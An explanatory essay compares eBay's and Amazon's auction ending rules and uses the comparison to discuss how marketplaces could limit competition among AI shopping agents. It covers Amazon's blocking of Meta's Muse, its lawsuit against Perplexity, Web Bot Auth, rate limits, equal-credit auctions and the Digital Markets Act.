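Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran online auctions under similar rules. On both sites, bidders could enter the most they would pay, and the site then bid for them, going only as high as needed to keep them ahead. The main difference was how an auction ended. eBay closed its auctions at a fixed time, while on Amazon a bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

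Suppose a collector would pay up to $100 for a lamp at auction. A rival would pay up to $90 but has entered a maximum bid of only $40, planning to raise it if someone outbids him. If the collector enters $100 days before the auction ends, the rival goes up to $90 and she pays about $91. If she enters it five seconds before the end on eBay, he has no time to respond and she pays about $41. On Amazon he would get ten more minutes to respond, so she gains nothing by waiting.

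Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 480 eBay and Amazon auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. The sample had 120 computer auctions and 120 antiques auctions from each site. For Amazon, they measured how late a bid was against the time the auction would have closed without it.

| Time before the deadline | eBay auctions with a bid (of 240) | Amazon auctions with a bid (of 240) |
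|---|---|---|
| Last ten seconds | 29 | 0 |
| Last minute | 89 | 1 |
| Last ten minutes | 132 | 28 |
| Last hour | 163 | 54 |

People chose which site to use, so eBay's bidders may have differed from Amazon's. But experienced bidders bid later than novices on eBay and somewhat earlier on Amazon, which suggests they had learned what each rule rewarded. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) reports controlled experiments in which the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference. The effect may not be equally strong everywhere, because Roth and Ockenfels mention a less clear pattern in a preliminary study of Yahoo auctions, where sellers could choose either kind of ending.

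Bidding last on eBay took effort and often failed. Some bidders synchronised their computer clocks with the site's, and companies sold software that placed bids in the final seconds. Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute, and a fifth replied. Of those, 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived too late. Amazon's rule removed most of the reason to bid last without requiring Amazon to detect bidding software.

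eBay was still the more popular site. It had about ten times as many listings in the computer category, and a buyer has little use for a better rule if the sellers are elsewhere. Some bidders also had good reason to prefer the fixed ending. An antiques expert who bids early reveals to other bidders that the object is valuable, but if she bids late, they have little time to respond. On eBay, 59% of antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40% of computer auctions.

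Amazon's rule would need a minimum raise to work well for AI agents, which do not get bored. Suppose two agents raise the price from $40 to $90 one cent at a time, each waiting until the ten minutes have almost run out. They would make 5,000 bids over about 35 days. With a minimum raise of $1, they would finish in just over eight hours.

### The rules that agents face now

Large retailers' rules for AI agents mostly govern whether an agent may enter, not how hard it may compete. In February 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to ban agents that buy on someone's behalf without eBay's permission. Amazon had blocked several bots by November 2025, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025).

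On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

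Amazon argues that a company offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and accept those businesses' decisions on whether to take part. It complains that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because users' details go into secure storage that the agent can use but not read.

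The dispute over identification matters for any future limit. Websites traditionally use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. The file lists visitors by the name each program gives, and obeying it is voluntary. According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Muse gave no name that Amazon could list, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use.

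A newer method, Web Bot Auth, makes an agent's name harder to fake. A developer publishes a cryptographic key, its agent signs each request with a matching secret key, and the website checks the signature. A shop can then tell which company's software is visiting, but not which customer sent it. An agent can also leave its requests unsigned and pass for an ordinary browser.

Some rules do restrain how participants compete. Many websites set rate limits, which cap the number of requests from one account or internet address in a given time. Betting exchanges, which work much like prediction markets, also delay orders. Betfair holds bets placed during a match for several seconds but lets people cancel at once, so a spectator who sees a goal cannot easily profit from people watching a delayed broadcast. This resembles the asymmetric speed bump that American regulators barred Cboe from introducing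 for shares.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon first tried to use laws against hacking to keep agents out. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. A court soon put the order on hold, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

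On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the court had to decide who accesses Amazon's computers when the assistant shops.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Perplexity's shopping assistant works. The browser runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

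According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of agents into criminals. They stressed that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, so an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently.

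On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

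The ruling leaves a marketplace free to set terms for its customers, including limits on what their agents do. It also makes it easier to limit customers rather than software companies. A person who shops through Comet is logged in to an Amazon account, so Amazon could cap the number of requests from that account without knowing whether a human or an agent made them.

### Limits that a marketplace could set

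Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people should design markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. They expect personal AI assistants to negotiate with one another faster and faster to get better deals for their users, much as trading firms came to trade shares faster and faster. Constant negotiation would also give more capable agents many more chances to win better terms.

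A marketplace could use timed rounds to remove the advantage of speed. In Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. An operator could collect offers for ten seconds and pass them on together in random order, much as a batch auction does with orders for shares. A business that answered in one second would then have no advantage over one that took nine. Businesses could still use the full ten seconds to run more expensive models, so some of the competition would shift from speed to computing power. That would be an improvement if the extra computing produced better offers and not only better sales talk.

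Limits on messages would reduce flooding. In Anthropic's experiment, agents sent more than 20,000 requests for each job the shared system accepted. A charge of a tenth of a cent per request would have added about $20 to the cost of each job, so an agent that paid its own costs would have had good reason to stop. A fixed allowance of messages would also work, but agents could put several offers into one message or negotiate elsewhere.

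Computing power is much harder to cap, because a marketplace's operator cannot see what happens on other companies' servers. The operator could require agents to run on its own machines and count their processor time, as Formula One counts simulation time. Developers could then do more of the work beforehand by training a better model or preparing answers. The operator's competitors might also reject the requirement, because it would give the operator access to their software.

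A marketplace can more easily limit how many jobs an agent takes at once. Chiu and colleagues allowed three per round in their main experiment. An operator could also spread work more widely, without capping anyone, by dividing jobs into more categories. In the same simulated market, going from one kind of job to 64 lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.70 to 0.24. The coefficient is 0 when every agent gets the same amount of work and approaches 1 when one agent gets it all. Neither limiting jobs nor adding categories would stop agents from undercutting each other on price.

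Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions for resources that agents share, such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. Each user gets the same amount of a special currency, which their agent uses to bid. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for a fair division: nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

For example, Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana's agent buys an hour of priority computing for 60, and Ben's buys access to a data set for 50. Ana values the hour at 80 credits and the data set at 30, while Ben values the hour at 50 and the data set at 70.

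| User | Value of own purchase and leftover credits | Value of the other's purchase and leftover credits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 + 40 = 120 | 30 + 50 = 80 |
| Ben | 70 + 50 = 120 | 50 + 40 = 90 |

Neither envies the other, so the division passes the test. Ana cannot outbid Ben merely because she is richer, and if both raise their bids, they spend only credits, not computing power or staff time. But the test compares only what people bought. If Ana's agent gets twice as much done in an hour as Ben's, she still has an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that abler agents may also bid more cleverly, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent.

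An equal endowment also stays equal only if users cannot buy more credits. Tomašev and colleagues want rules on exchanging the special currency for ordinary money, since it would be of little use if nobody could convert it. Even if direct sales were banned, a rich user could pay others to bid for her.

| Limit | What the operator would measure | How a principal could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed rounds | When each offer arrives | Learn about requests before the round opens |
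| Message allowance | Messages sent | Combine offers or negotiate elsewhere |
| Computing allowance | Processor time on the operator's machines | Do the work beforehand on other machines |
| Job limit | Jobs held at one time | Take more jobs in another company's name |
| Equal credits | Credits received and spent | Pay other users for their credits |

### One principal with a thousand agents

Most of these limits fail if one principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, can enter as many agents as it likes. If each agent may send ten messages a minute, a principal with 1,000 agents can send 10,000. Suppose a marketplace awards a contract by a draw among 100 principals. If 99 enter one agent each and the last enters 1,000, the last has a 91% chance of winning instead of 1%. Employers did the same with duplicate registrations in the American visa lottery, but copying software is far easier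 than finding another employer.

An entry fee is a poor substitute for identifying principals. If a contract is worth $1,000 and each entry costs 10 cents, a principal whose 99 rivals enter once each does best with about 900 entries. The fee must reach about $9.80 before a second entry stops being worthwhile. An honest principal would then pay that fee for a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1,000, which is worth $10, so the operator would take nearly the whole value of the contract in fees. A marketplace that can recognise principals could instead allow each one a single free entry.

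Limits therefore have to apply to principals, and agents need credentials that link them to their principals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some markets may need strict rules on credentials, registration and monitoring. A marketplace could check a passport or a company's registration once, then give all of that principal's agents one shared allowance. It should not set allowances by developer, because a company like Perplexity serves many unrelated customers, who would have to share one allowance.

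Companies can still create subsidiaries, and people can rent out their accounts. Formula One requires teams to report on related companies for this reason, and a marketplace could treat firms with the same owner as one principal. It could also look for accounts that share a bank card or always bid together. But separate customers who use the same model may behave alike, so similar bids alone do not prove that one principal controls the accounts.

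Identity checks also have drawbacks for honest users. They would let the operator link everything a person's agents look for, and they might exclude people without the right documents. An independent body could check identities instead and give the marketplace only one fixed code for each principal. The marketplace could then enforce its limits without learning anyone's name, as long as no one could get two codes.

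### When the operator has its own agent

Amazon competes with the agents it excludes. In May 2026 it put its own AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, as Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports. The court said an injunction would reduce consumers' choice, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

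Amazon's concern about stored passwords is reasonable whatever its commercial motives. Its complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages is more commercial, since Amazon sells advertising on those pages and an agent may ignore it. An outright ban addresses both concerns, so it does not show which matters more to Amazon. A rule admitting any agent that meets a published security standard would address the password concern without protecting Alexa from competition.

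The same problem could arise with limits on effort. An operator might limit each outside agent to ten messages a minute while letting its own agent read the whole catalogue directly. It could also set a ten-second round but let its own agent see the other offers before bidding. To prevent this, the operator would have to apply each limit to its own agent and let an outside auditor check the records.

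The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 bars the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. Gatekeepers also may not use sellers' non-public data to compete with those sellers. The European Commission named Amazon's marketplace as a gatekeeper service in 2023. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

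The EU's Digital Markets Act fits shopping agents imperfectly. Its general duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not marketplaces. Customers can authorise another company to receive their data from a gatekeeper, which could give an outside agent their order history but not necessarily the right to place an order. The United States has no equivalent law. A Senate committee approved a bill in 2022 to stop platforms from favouring their own products, but the full Senate never voted on it.

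A marketplace that sets a limit on its own also runs less legal risk than rivals that agree on one, though a dominant company may still break competition law by excluding competitors. Marketplaces that agreed on a shared limit would face the same difficulties as AI companies that want to slow down together.

Competition between marketplaces may restrain an operator more than the law does. *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, from the research firm EMARKETER, argues that Amazon can keep agents out at little risk while few people use them, but will become more vulnerable the longer it does so. A shopper whose agent cannot enter Amazon may let it buy from another retailer. Competition could also undo a useful limit if agents that gain from speed or flooding take their customers to a marketplace without one. A limit is more likely to survive if it saves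 buyers and sellers enough for them to stay. They may also stay simply because everyone else is there, as eBay's lead over Amazon in auctions suggests.
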